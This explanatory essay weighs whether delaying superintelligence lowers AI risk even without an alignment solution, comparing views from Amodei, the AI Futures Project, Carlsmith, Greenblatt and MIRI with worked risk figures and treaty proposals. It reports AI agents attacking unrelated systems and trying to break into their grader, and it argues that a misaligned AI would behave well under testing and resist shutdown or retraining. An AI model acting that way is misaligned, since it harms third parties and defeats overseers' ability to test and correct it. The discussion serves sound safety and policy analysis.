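# Does buying time for AI safety pay off if no solution arrives?

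## What buying time means, and what it can buy

In AI safety debates, buying time means any action that postpones superintelligence or slows the last steps towards it, so that safety work has longer to catch up. Proposals differ widely in how much time they would buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it arrives in the same scenario without a deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an open-ended halt until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

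None of these proposals comes with a guarantee. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2040 scenario, call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Their co-author Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligence safe, even if AI systems speed up the research. A delay may therefore end before anyone has an answer. Some people think each month of it would still have made the outcome a little safer, while others think the time counts only if somebody solves the problem.

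The job is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could do otherwise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent failure. In an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities.

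Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) specify in *The Problem* that this includes economic, scientific and military ability, which is why the goals of such a system matter so much more than those of a chatbot. In a misaligned takeover, the outcome they fear, AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over human affairs, whether or not people survive. A solution is a method, not necessarily a mathematical proof, that makes superintelligence safe enough to build with high confidence.

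### Where the delay falls

A year of delay can come before any dangerous system exists, lengthen the dangerous stage, or take the form of a stop at some chosen point. Safety researchers can do very different things with the year in each case.

Buying time early is the oldest proposal and the most doubted. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged many alignment researchers to move into "buying time" work, such as persuading AI laboratories of the danger or getting them to publish fewer advances. They distinguished a general slowdown from a year gained at the end, when a nearly finished system fails a safety test and its developer holds back. Both give researchers more time while their field gains people and knowledge, but only the year at the end gives them powerful AI assistants and a clear view of the kind of system they have to make safe. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research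 with such assistants might plausibly be worth five to ten ordinary years.

Sceptics take the same observation further. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, lists the objection that if safety work is nearly useless ahead of time, an early delay does no harm but gains little, and the best strategy is to get close to dangerous AI and then stop. Amodei makes a similar argument about the 2023 calls for a pause. He says that the models of that period could not deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that progress might partly catch up with its old trend after an early delay. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the dangerous stage would pass faster,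 leaving people less time when they need it most.

Slowing progress through the dangerous stage is aimed at that point. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, said in Axios's *First look* at the scenario that development should happen over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Amodei's "pacing" is a similar idea, since he says it does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

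A rule of this sort can delay advanced AI by more or less time than the rule itself lasts. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the waiting period would delay ASI by about four months. Using the same group's modelling, Lifland finds that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A figure such as "two months" or "a year" could therefore refer to either the length of the rule or the delay in AI's arrival.

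A stop at a chosen point can be a pause, which has a limited length, or a halt, which lasts until stated conditions are met. How long a developer can stop on its own depends on its lead time, the time it can spend on safety before others overtake it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback if the world fails to agree on a global pause, in which the safety-minded companies run ahead, then "burn the lead" at the last possible moment by doing alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. The stop lasts as long as the lead does, perhaps two months or six. Alexander prefers a global pause, which would ideally last decades but needs governments to agree.

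Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the picture of one big stop is misleading. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he prefers a regime that requires developers to meet standards at each new level of ability before they move to the next. Under such a regime, nobody assumes that the problem is solved once and for all, or that the race resumes after a single pause as if nothing had happened.

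These forms can be roughly converted into one another. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* counts a full stop of one year, with all of a company's resources on safety, as equal to two years with half of its computing power and researchers on safety. The commenter considers both "a 1 year pause", provided they come at about the time when AI takes over AI research. This measures a delay by the amount of safety work done during it, so a year with no safety work would count as zero.

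### What the time is for

Amodei complained that nobody behind the early proposals could say what they would do with the time. Advocates now give three answers: research, institutions and public awareness.

The most obvious use of extra time is safety research. Carlsmith argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next one won't be fatal. Handing the research to AI systems speeds it up, but how much time those systems have still matters. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland asks instead how long it would take to make the risk very small, a stricter standard, and thinks the answer is many years. These views differ less than they seem to, because a delay can greatly reduce a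 large risk and still leave much of it.

Institutions are the rules and bodies that decide who may build what, and on what evidence. A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* says a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up governance that reduces the risk after the pause ends. Amodei and Alexander describe this kind of work, such as giving outside evaluators access to a company's models or developing technology to verify that other countries keep to a treaty. Institutions also matter because alignment would not remove the danger of concentrated power. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies race and somehow succeed in aligning their systems, a tiny group of people will control the only superintelligences in the world. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, list avoiding concentrated power alongside alignment among the things a slower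 decade is meant to achieve.

Public awareness includes awareness among voters, politicians and the people inside the laboratories. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how companies and governments use the technology, and that public deliberation needs time. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay gives society "more time to prepare". Larsen and colleagues argued more specifically in 2022 that laboratories which take the danger seriously will accept a higher "alignment tax" (the extra cost of building a system safely) and are less likely to release a system that fails its tests. Such concern can decide whether existing research gets used, because a safety method protects no one if nobody will accept its cost.

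The three also reinforce one another. A more worried public may allow a longer delay, and a longer delay gives more time for research. But only research can produce a solution in the sense defined above, so it helps to count the chance of a solution separately from a delay's other possible effects.

### Counting what a delay is worth

The risk that remains after a delay has two parts. Either someone finds a solution before the delay ends, or nobody does:

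**risk after a delay = (1 − chance of a solution) × risk without a solution + chance of a solution × small remaining risk**

The chance of a solution is the probability that someone finds one before the delay ends. The risk without a solution is the probability of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence before anyone finds a solution. A small risk remains even with a solution, because a good method can fail or a careless developer can ignore it.

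The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the risk is 60% with no delay, and a one-year delay brings a 20% chance of a solution, which would lower the risk to 5%.

Suppose first that the risk without a solution stays at 60% during the year. The total risk is then 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. The year lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, entirely because someone might find a solution.

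Now suppose that the year also does some good even if no solution arrives. Researchers might get better at catching a misbehaving system, or a regulator might gain the power to stop a reckless company, so that the risk without a solution falls from 60% to 50%. The total risk is then 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 5%, or 41%. The year now reduces the risk by 19 points, the same 11 as before plus 8 from the four cases in five in which no solution arrives.

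All of this is a judgement made before the delay, by someone deciding whether to support it. If no solution has arrived by the end of the year, the benefit depends on how far the risk without one has fallen. If that risk is still 60%, superintelligence is as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier. If it has fallen to 50%, the year lowered the risk by ten percentage points, even though the research failed at its main aim.

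People who argue about delay often confuse the two judgements. A year of delay that produced no solution may still have been a good decision, just as a drug trial can be worth funding even if it fails. The year was worth 11 points when the outcome was unknown. But it is a mistake to promise those 11 points to someone who has already lived through a year without a solution. The case for a second year depends on the current risk and a new estimate of the chance of success, which is probably lower if a year of hard work has shown that the problem is harder than it looked.

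The formula leaves out the background risk of a delay. People keep dying, and wars and pandemics remain possible, for as long as there is no superintelligence that might prevent them. Carlsmith puts the average person's ordinary risk of death at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million annual deaths among 8 billion people, and uses 0.1% a year as a rough figure for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. Even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades, and warns that the background risk could itself rise if AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

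The invented year easily clears that low threshold when judged beforehand, with either 11 points or 19. Judged afterwards, with no solution found, it clears the threshold only if the risk without a solution fell. If that risk stayed the same, the year was a small net loss. Carlsmith reports a related point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who weighs delay by the interests of people now alive: how fast the risk falls is roughly what matters, even when it starts as high as 99%.

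The disagreement about unsuccessful delay is mainly about whether the risk without a solution falls with time. Carlsmith believes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. The commenter who defined the one-year pause thinks it better to aim at cutting the risk from 40% to 20% than to hold out for a level under 5%, which makes sense only if partial reductions are possible. Bensinger and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding. Someone who believes that can accept the 20% chance of success and every other figure in the example, and still conclude that a year spent refining present methods without finding a solution leaves the risk about where it was.

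## The view that every month of delay lowers the risk

Many people who favour delay expect steadier returns than Bensinger and colleagues do. They think each extra month of safety work lowers the risk somewhat, even if the delay ends without a solution. This view depends on delay producing more safety research, and on that research lowering the risk before it amounts to a solution. The best-known argument, from 2022, is mostly about the amount of research.

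### The 2022 argument

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Larsen and colleagues estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the technical problem. They wanted that share to fall to about 50%, with the other half buying time. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks) within 5 to 15 years and thought the approaches available then were unlikely to make it safe.

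Buying time could mean talking to staff at AI companies, or running experiments that turn a theoretical worry into something an engineer can see. Supporters of this approach gave the example of a paper by Lauro Langosco showing that an AI agent can seem to learn one goal while learning another. They also liked Beth Barnes's project to develop tests for dangerous models.

Their main reason was that postponing AGI by a month gives an extra month to every alignment researcher, including the best ones, whom the post describes as plausibly more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. A month gained late would count for more, since the field would by then be larger and better informed. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first has finished. Hiring does little to speed up that kind of work, but a delay leaves more time for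 it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar case that longer timelines let people build up resources and improve their strategic and conceptual understanding before the critical period.

Larsen and colleagues also hoped that AI assistants would make the last months more productive, though this was speculation in 2022. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have since tested AI agents that propose their own training methods and data. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, the best methods significantly reduced the problem, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained against. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so an agent can try something, check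 the score and try again. Agents may find it harder to solve problems that nobody knows how to score.

### What one person's delay is worth

A commenter under the 2022 post expressed the main reason as a formula. Suppose an average researcher does x units of alignment work a month and has n months before AI transforms the world. A researcher who stays in research adds x × n units. One who works on delay instead, and postpones the transformation by m months, gives each of the field's p researchers m more months, which adds x × m × p units. Buying time does more good if m × p is greater than n.

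Others who discussed the post estimated that about 300 people work in the field. An average researcher then does about 0.3% of the field's work, so a month spent buying time is worth as much as a month of research if it delays AI by 0.3% of a month, or roughly two and a half hours. Five years of buying time would need to delay AI by about six days.

Six days may still be hard to get. One guess in the same discussion was that 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable. If they all contributed equally, persuading one of them to stop for a month would delay progress by a 30,000th of a month, a hundredth of the break-even amount. To break even, a time-buyer would have to cancel out the work of about 100 people. Convincing one leading company to hold back a model might do that, but a few talks to its staff probably wouldn't. Larsen and colleagues made a rough calculation, which they were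 already revising, that an hour spent buying time produced 1.5 to 5 hours' worth of research, far less than a 300-fold return. In a field of 300 average researchers, even the higher figure means delaying AI by one minute for each hour of that work.

Some researchers get much more done than others, but the formula counts every research month the same. Someone who does 50 times as much as the average researcher would have to gain five days of delay to make up for each month away from research, and someone who does 100 times as much would have to gain ten. Larsen and colleagues accepted this and advised anyone with a good chance of being exceptional to stay in research. But they admitted that feedback in the field is poor, and that it is extremely hard to tell who will excel, even among the most promising tenth of junior researchers.

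Early research can also be worth more than its share of the total. The commenter who wrote the formula later pointed out that a good idea makes everyone who learns it more productive, but takes time to spread. A researcher who leaves research early to buy time gives up those gains too. This effect may partly cancel out the extra value claimed for the last months.

Effort spent on delay could instead go into recruiting. In the formula, a field with 10% more people does as much extra work as one with 10% more time, so the better choice is whichever takes less effort to achieve. Another commenter thought that would usually be recruiting, since doubling a small field is relatively easy, while delay requires many companies to stop doing something they have strong incentives to do. This is a serious objection to the 2022 advice about careers, but it is weaker against a law that slows AI companies,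 because a government can pass one without taking many researchers away from their work.

The multiplier also applies to mistakes, so if a campaign brings AGI forward by a day, 300 researchers each lose a day. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that many such efforts speed AI up, because people who hear how powerful it will be want to help build it so that they have a say in how it is used. Larsen's biggest worry was that slowing down the most careful companies might allow a less careful one to get there first. The post's answer was that most of the danger came from not having a solution, so it was worth accepting some of that risk for a better chance of finding one. The post's case for delay therefore relied mainly on the chance of a solution, while others argued that the extra work would pay off without one.

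### Why partial success might count

The strongest objection to the phrase "solving the problem" came from a commenter called TW123, who otherwise agreed with much of the post. TW123 argued that there will never be a moment when the problem is solved, only systems that are more or less reliable, unless somebody finds a mathematical proof that an AI is beneficial, which TW123 thought highly unlikely. Another commenter suggested counting the problem as solved if the chance of AI killing more than a billion people within five years of AGI is below 10%. Because the risk is continuous, any such threshold leaves out valuable progress. Work that cut the chance from 40% to 15% would not count as solving the problem, even though it would remove most of the danger.

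In a comment on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post by Josh Clymer, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how partial success could work. A critic had asked why he thought ordinary machine-learning research made up most of the work that alignment requires. Greenblatt replied that he did not accept the framing of "the necessary work for solving alignment".

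Greenblatt starts with the worst kind of misalignment, in which AI systems deliberately mislead their testers or do things that are obviously dangerous and unintended. Making this less likely lowers the risk as soon as AI systems are dangerous, whether or not anyone understands them deeply. At some point people will probably let AI systems make most near-term decisions and do most of the work. Greenblatt thinks this handoff will very likely go well only if people avoid the worst misalignment in systems capable enough to replace them and get some other things right. In his view, ordinary research can help a lot with both, and much of it will be easier once there are powerful systems to experiment on. He guesses that a huge amount of such research, done very well at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%.

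His critic thought a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the safety measures would tend to work or fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have three measures, each with a 50% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. If the measures fail independently, all three fail one time in eight, and a 50% risk falls to about 6%. If they always fail together, having three is no better than having one, and the risk falls only to 25%. Greenblatt's figure is also a guess about a very large effort, so dividing it up doesn't give the value of an ordinary month.

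A delay could also lower the risk by making developers more careful with methods they already have. In 2022 Larsen and colleagues thought that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, there was only about a 20% chance that the company would use any given safety measure from a list of known proposals. If concern at the companies raised that figure, the risk would fall without any new research. TW123 argued more broadly for the safety culture found in fields that deal with dangerous technology, where people look for failures before they happen, distrust simple explanations of accidents, watch systems for unexpected behaviour and share warnings freely within an organisation. TW123 expected these habits to help even if no company slowed down. Habryka doubted that a general concern for safety would achieve much. He argued that learning to say safety matters doesn't improve the decisions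 of people who can't follow a long argument, or whose incentives discourage them from trying. He thought it more useful to help them see the effects of their actions clearly.

### How fast the risk would fall

Steady progress can mean that risk falls by a fixed number of percentage points a year or by a fixed share of whatever risk remains. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses fixed points. It puts the risk at 50% if superintelligence arrives immediately and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one point, so reaching a risk near zero takes about 50 years. McAleese expected progress to slow as the easiest problems were solved and to speed up as the field grew and its research became more relevant, and guessed that these effects would roughly balance. McAleese added that even if progress were uneven, its average rate would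 still be linear. That is true but not much help, since any path has an average rate, including one on which nothing improves until the final year.

If research finds and removes some of the remaining ways for things to go wrong, it is more natural to assume that each year of delay removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten. The risk keeps falling without ever reaching zero, but the yearly reduction shrinks from five percentage points in the first year to fewer than two in the tenth.

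The share itself may also fall as the easy problems run out. In the last row of the table, it falls by a tenth each year, from 10% to 9% to 8.1%. That row is an invented example, as are all the others except McAleese's one point a year.

| How the risk falls from 50% | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 49% | 48% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
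| 5 points a year | 45% | 40% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% of what remains | 45% | 40.5% | 29.5% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| 10%, then 9%, then 8.1% and so on | 45% | 41% | 32.6% | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The last three rows are almost identical for the first two years, so a promising start would give people little evidence of which one they were on. With shrinking cuts, every year of delay lowers the risk, but never below about 18%.

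Even if each year of delay cut the remaining AI risk by 10%, waiting would eventually stop being worthwhile, because background risk accumulates in the meantime. With Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1% a year for other existential catastrophes, that point would come after about 37 years, when the AI risk had fallen to 1%. Adding his 0.75% a year for ordinary deaths would bring it forward to about 17 years, when the AI risk would be 8.5%.

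In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, that falls by a constant percentage. Each month of safety research at a normal pace cuts the remaining hazard by about 8%, so 36% is left after a year. The model assumes that this research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects every later system, an assumption that needs separate evidence. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that the hazard halves about every eight months, or every 2.9 months if a company puts all of its computing power into safety. Using 20 times the usual computing power for safety makes the hazard fall less than three times as fast, because the model assumes that some learning needs only time and that extra computing power has diminishing returns.

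When the hazard falls at a steady rate, the total risk falls unevenly. If the total risk is 75%, halving the hazard brings it to 50%, and halving the hazard again brings it to 29%. For someone who puts the risk at 99%, the first halving brings it only to 90%, and the second to 68%. A pessimist could therefore accept Gan's constant rate of progress and still expect a short delay to achieve little.

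Delay can also increase the risk in Gan's model. A pause stops the hazard that comes from training stronger systems, but the hazard from systems already in use continues every month while researchers work. Extra time lowers the total risk only if the protection gained outweighs the added exposure. If all the danger came from systems in use and did not depend on their capability, slower development would increase the risk even though safety research was making progress.

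The 8% is based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. The project puts the risk at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause. With other judgements about the effect of a pause, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gets monthly rates from 0.060 to 0.117, compared with 0.086 in Gan's main case. A year of research leaves about half of the hazard at the low end and about a quarter at the high end. The whole range assumes that research reduces the hazard. If it doesn't, a longer wait only adds exposure, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

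## The view that delay helps only if alignment is solved

Gan's models assume that each month of research removes some of the danger. The most pessimistic people in the debate, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject that assumption. MIRI is a nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and has moved towards policy since 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the same prediction of extinction as Bensinger and colleagues. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, take that prediction as the starting point for their draft treaty.

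Yudkowsky believes that extra safety work does not prevent catastrophe unless the total reaches some threshold. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that people have to solve the problem at a minimum strength and difficulty, and that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The standard is high but not absolute. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky also says he never wanted a mathematical proof that an AI is safe, which he thinks mathematics cannot supply. TW123's point that no single moment will mark the problem as solved is compatible with a threshold, because a method can be far too weak even if nobody can say exactly when a better one becomes strong enough.

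### Why a near miss is still a miss

Yudkowsky makes the argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He begins by arguing that researchers can learn only from experiments that don't kill everyone when they go wrong, which limits them to AI too weak to take over. Their methods then have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's online material, which calls these two conditions "Before" and "After".

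An AI that reasons well can also tell whether a revolt would succeed, so if it has unintended goals, it has good reason to behave during any test in which a revolt would fail. Yudkowsky compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, even though only the billion is worth stealing.

Yudkowsky's main example of a near miss is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992 and that, in his words, "almost worked". Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment on Earth under conditions resembling those in space. They lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground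 could have reproduced that journey faithfully. He thinks AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its fuel lines, and face a much bigger difference between test conditions and real ones.

A plan to fix mistakes later may not help if a mistake prevents the fix. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a repair. The danger is greater with superintelligence, because a misaligned system might deliberately prevent its developers from shutting it down or retraining it.

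On this view, tests on weak systems leave out the conditions that matter most. The real trial is the first system strong enough to overpower humans, and if that trial fails, nobody will be able to use the lessons. A team that had fixed nine of a design's ten potentially fatal faults would end up no better off than a team that had fixed none.

Yudkowsky uses France's defeat in 1940 to answer an objection he expects, that people will have many chances to learn because AI will improve gradually and early systems will make survivable mistakes. The French army could lose many individual clashes without losing the war, and it had spent years building the Maginot Line of forts. But it expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days. The advance was faster, and France did not get to fight the war again. Yudkowsky treats a scheme in which several AIs keep one another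 in check the same way, because nobody can try another if the whole scheme fails.

An early, failed revolt might still serve as a warning. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers an AI that has a 10% chance of taking over but might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. People would learn something from surviving the attempt, but they would still face an untested situation once an AI had a 95% chance of success.

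A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay accepts that there is a first critical try but questions how much follows from it. The commenter argues that researchers can study a kind of misalignment that appears early, and that if it appears late, earlier AI systems may be able to do much of the research or even take it over. Either way, the commenter says, the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and the essay's argument doesn't settle that.

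The examples support the commenter on this point. The Mars Observer failed, but Viking 1 operated on the surface of Mars for six years before the faulty update. Nobody could repeat either launch, yet good preparation made success more likely. Irreversible failure makes the outcome all-or-nothing, but the probability of success can still rise gradually. Yudkowsky's conclusion that an extra month is worth almost nothing therefore also depends on his claim that present methods are so inadequate that a month's progress leaves the chance of success near zero. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes but no theory of why they worked, and says that competent engineers would refuse the job.

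### The S-shaped success curve

Yudkowsky explains why work can achieve so little in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), a dialogue about a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company's boss is not worried about people tricking the drones into handing over money. An investor hopes that a few tips could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

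A security expert replies that the number of percentage points an improvement adds depends on a project's starting odds. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against the project, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. It could make sense, however, to look for ways to raise a 15% chance to 30% or even 80%.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each round of work multiplies the odds by the same amount, the probability of success plotted against the amount of work forms an S-shaped (logistic) curve, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top. The table continues the expert's example, assuming for illustration that the project can keep making fivefold improvements.

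| Fivefold improvements so far | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 10 | 91% |

The first six improvements together raise the chance by 1.5 percentage points, while the ninth alone raises it by 38. If each took a year, a six-year delay would barely reduce the risk at the end, and a nine-year delay would probably succeed. But the ninth year adds so much only because of the eight years before it. The early work helps if there is time for the work that follows, and is almost entirely wasted if developers build superintelligence too soon.

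The curve has no sudden threshold, so the claim that delay helps *only* if it brings a solution is an approximation. It is very accurate at the bottom of the curve but poor in the middle. A single fivefold improvement raises the chance from 15% to about 47%, which is still well short of a solution.

The argument therefore depends on where AI safety is on the curve, which can't be worked out from the curve's shape. Yudkowsky puts it near the bottom. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to him on LessWrong, he thinks humanity is very likely doomed, nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, and people should try to improve the odds even if the percentage hardly changes. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks the chance of success is already 15% or 30% can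 accept Yudkowsky's curve and his point about irreversible failure and still expect a year of delay to help a lot.

### A halt that lasts until there is a solution

People who hold the threshold view often want the longest delay. If a few months of work are nearly useless and a few decades might be enough, the sensible policy is to stop for as long as it takes. The LessWrong reply borrows an idea from card games, in which a losing player looks for the few cards that could still win (their "outs") and plans for drawing one. Governance that gives people more time is one way of looking for outs. In the online *Resources for Chapter 13* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

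Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would turn such a ban into law. It would forbid training AI systems with more than 10^24 calculations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. It would also move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. People could still use existing models and develop specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

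The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods make the limits on computing power less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, five years of unrestricted research would cut the computing power needed by a factor of more than 200. The halt would also have to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

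Under the open-ended agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on fundamental changes. A technical body could adjust the computing limits unless the council objected. The members would review the agreement every three years, and any country could leave after giving a year's notice.

Barnett and Scher propose something similar in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), but in two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development when they choose. They could then use it to impose a "Halt" until the field had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades of research. The Halt is the only one of the four futures they compare in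 which they rate the risk of losing control of AI as low. They also list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

Scher and colleagues are more specific about when to resume, though they leave the details open. They suggest waiting for a strong alignment field with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment or for preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

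These conditions are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument about testing. During a halt, researchers would test systems too weak to take over, and he says that success with such systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Passing these tests for decades instead of months would not fix that weakness.

Yudkowsky's remarks about engineering suggest that a halt should end when researchers can explain in advance why a method will work on a system they have never built. NASA's engineers could attempt a Mars mission because they understood why their design ought to work, and testing helped them find what they had missed. For AI, a record of correct predictions about weaker systems would support such an explanation but could not replace it. Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence" could mean this or much less, and the governments making the decision might not know the difference.

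### Whether a halt has a way out

Supporters of a managed slowdown, sometimes called Plan A, have argued online with defenders of MIRI's approach about how a halt would end. Under a managed slowdown, governments would control the pace of development and let companies build stronger systems once they had made a credible case for safety. One supporter objected that MIRI's proposed treaty has no exit plan. A defender replied that the treaty would set up an international body that could judge future safety cases, and that a more detailed plan would be guesswork because later decision-makers will know more.

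The supporter answered that once the body starts approving new development, the halt has become a managed slowdown. The defender largely agreed and saw little difference between the plans, since people at MIRI also want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The defender described a halt as a managed slowdown plus two or three more steps. The supporter still thought MIRI's version did too little to speed up ordinary safety research and might slow it down, making a solution less likely in the time the halt gains.

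A deeper disagreement is about who will do the research. Supporters of a managed slowdown want to keep building stronger systems until they reach the most capable ones people can confidently control, then have those systems work on alignment. The supporter in the exchange thought this might well work but wasn't sure, and would fall back on making humans more intelligent if it didn't. War games had also made the supporter doubt that an international agreement would hold for decades, which makes early results more urgent.

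Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI systems to do alignment research. The first systems able to do it may not solve the hardest problems quickly, and stronger systems would be more dangerous. Even the first ones might be misaligned, and people would then need a way to get honest work out of them. Their treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. The disagreement is about whether AI becomes good enough to solve the hard parts of alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use.

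MIRI's supporters don't expect a halt to last indefinitely either. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a monitoring regime can't last forever, so people will need another way out. One possibility is to make humans smart enough to solve alignment themselves. That would take a long time, and if the halt collapsed halfway through, everyone would be back at or near the bottom of the curve. A managed slowdown is less vulnerable to this, but only if partial progress lowers the risk. The supporter in the exchange thought that going from no lead time to years or decades would make success substantially more likely, and that people would have to be extremely pessimistic about current methods to give that up.

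A shorter delay shows how demanding the threshold view is. Suppose the risk is 99%, and governments agree to a three-month pause with a 1% chance of producing a solution, which would cut the risk to 5%. Before the outcome is known, the pause lowers the expected risk by about 0.9 percentage points. If it ends without a solution, someone who holds the view strictly should accept that the risk is still 99%, despite three months of research.

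That person could still be glad of the pause. If superintelligence would almost certainly have killed everyone, the pause gave people three more months to live. Ordinary deaths during a delay count heavily against it in Carlsmith's calculation, but they matter much less here, because superintelligence had only a 1% chance of preventing them. The pause may also have left behind something that makes a longer halt easier, such as a register of chips or inspectors with access to data centres, if these survive. MIRI's route to a treaty begins with small steps like these. But their main conclusion should be that governments ought not to let development resume.

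It is harder to defend the claim that the three months also made superintelligence itself a little safer to build. Scher and colleagues come close to claiming this for a five-year pause, which they say "might reduce risk substantially" but might not be enough. If they mean that someone might find a solution in that time, the remark fits the threshold view. If they mean that the world would be much safer even without a solution, they are placing AI safety on the steeper part of the curve, where a shorter delay could also lower the risk.

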